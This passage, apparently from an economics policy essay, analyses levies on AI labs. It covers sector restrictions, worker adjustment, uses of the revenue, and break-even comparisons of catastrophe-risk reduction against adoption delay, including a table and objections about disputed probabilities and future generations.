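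A single rate also can't change which sectors adopt first, although it can delay adoption. Companies adopt earliest where they expect the least damage to themselves, and those uses may be dangerous to others. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait. This suggests that officials should combine a levy on labs with restrictions on particular uses.

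Slower adoption can also help workers. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies temporary taxes on new technology that give displaced workers more time to find other jobs or learn new skills. But even the prospect of a new rule can discourage innovation. Gans (2024) points to research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

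### Using the revenue

A levy meant to change behaviour raises less money the better it works. In the contest above, the capability levy would raise $9.9 billion if labs ignored it, but raises $6 billion because they cut back. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also expect taxes on harmful activities to raise only limited revenue.

The simplest use of the revenue is to pay everyone an equal share. This does not increase total income, but it raises poorer people's incomes by the largest percentage. Faivre and Cen suggest using AI taxes to retrain workers or to pay for government oversight, since regulators struggle to compete with companies for technical staff. Compensating displaced workers could take more money than labs make in profit. In Jackson and Kanik's example, a monopolist's entire profit covers those workers' losses only once AI is almost six times as productive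 as it was when companies first adopted it.

A government could also spend the revenue on safety research. Jones's model implies that the first dollar spent on reducing the risk yields about $3 of benefit if the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove half of it. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it yields only 30 cents. Depending on the size of the risk, spending the revenue on safety could therefore be the most valuable part of a levy or cost more than it returns.

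### A break-even calculation

In the main contest between identical labs, the capability levy lowers disaster risk by 2.5 percentage points. If a disaster would kill everyone, this reduction is worth $250,000 per person, using Jones's figure. The levy would break even if its other costs, mainly delay, equaled that amount, which is almost three years of output per person.

The table compares this with less favourable cases. If AI performance doubles every year, as assumed here, a model that is 22 percent weaker is about four months behind. Each year of delay costs a person the income AI would have added that year, assumed to be either 10 percent ($8,500) or 100 percent ($85,000) of their yearly income.

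| Case | Change in risk, points | Value per person | Delay caused | Break-even delay, AI adds 10% | Break-even delay, AI adds 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levy, risk starts at 16.7% | −2.5 | $250,000 | 4 months | 29 years | 2.9 years |
| Capability levy, risk starts at 2% | −0.4 | $40,000 | 6 months | 4.7 years | 5.6 months |
| Capability levy, risk starts at 0.1% | −0.02 | $2,000 | 6 months | 3 months | 9 days |
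| Compute levy, weak tradeoff (θ = 0.5) | +2.4 | −$240,000 | Some | None | None |

The levy easily passes in the first case. In the second, it passes if AI adds 10 percent to incomes but roughly breaks even if AI doubles them. In the third, it fails with either income gain. The 100 percent rate is much higher than anything American politicians have proposed, and a smaller levy would reduce risk less and cause a shorter delay.

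A levy that raises the risk has no break-even delay, because the delay is an additional loss. To be worthwhile, the levy would need other benefits worth $240,000 per person. Its revenue couldn't provide that, since $10 billion of revenue shared among all Americans is about $30 each.

A levy can also make domestic labs safer while raising total risk through foreign rivals. In Gan's model, limiting monthly risk only in the leading country lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts there from 67 to 50 percent, but raises the chance that it starts in the follower country from 13 to 47 percent. At Jones's value, the net increase of 17 percentage points would cost $1.7 million per person.

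### Objections to these sums

The result depends on disputed probabilities. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. He uses 1 percent as a cautious baseline. When he varied the risk between 0 and 2 percent, along with his other assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing it averaged 8.1 percent of national output a year but was zero in a third of the simulations. The fall in risk from a levy is even harder to estimate than the risk itself, and the 2.5-point estimate comes from a model that nobody has tested against real labs.

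Multiplying $100,000 by the change in risk also becomes less reliable as the change grows. People give up luxuries before necessities, so giving up each further dollar hurts them more. In Jones's baseline, the recommended spending on reducing the risk is 40 percent of output under a simple approximation but 15.8 percent under the full calculation. The $250,000 in the first case is therefore probably too high, but even if AI doubled incomes, it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than eight to change the result there.

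The delay costs above count only lost income, but AI might also save lives. In earlier work, Jones found that people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it would lower the death rate. Suppose AI would cut the annual US death rate from 0.9 to 0.7 percent. A year's delay would then cost another $20,000 per person, more than twice the $8,500 of lost income. The break-even delay would fall from 29 years to about 9 in the first case, and from three months to less than one month in the third. These figures may overstate the loss, because many of the people saved would be old, while the $10 million is the value of a life with decades left.

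Finally, the sums count only people alive today. Human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, whereas a delay of a few months would harm them very little. Jones considers one future generation as large as the present population and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of avoiding extinction, so the 2.5 points would be worth $750,000 per person. Counting more generations would raise the figure further, while someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing would keep it at $250,000. Future generations would also matter much less to the calculation if the disaster killed many people without ending humanity.
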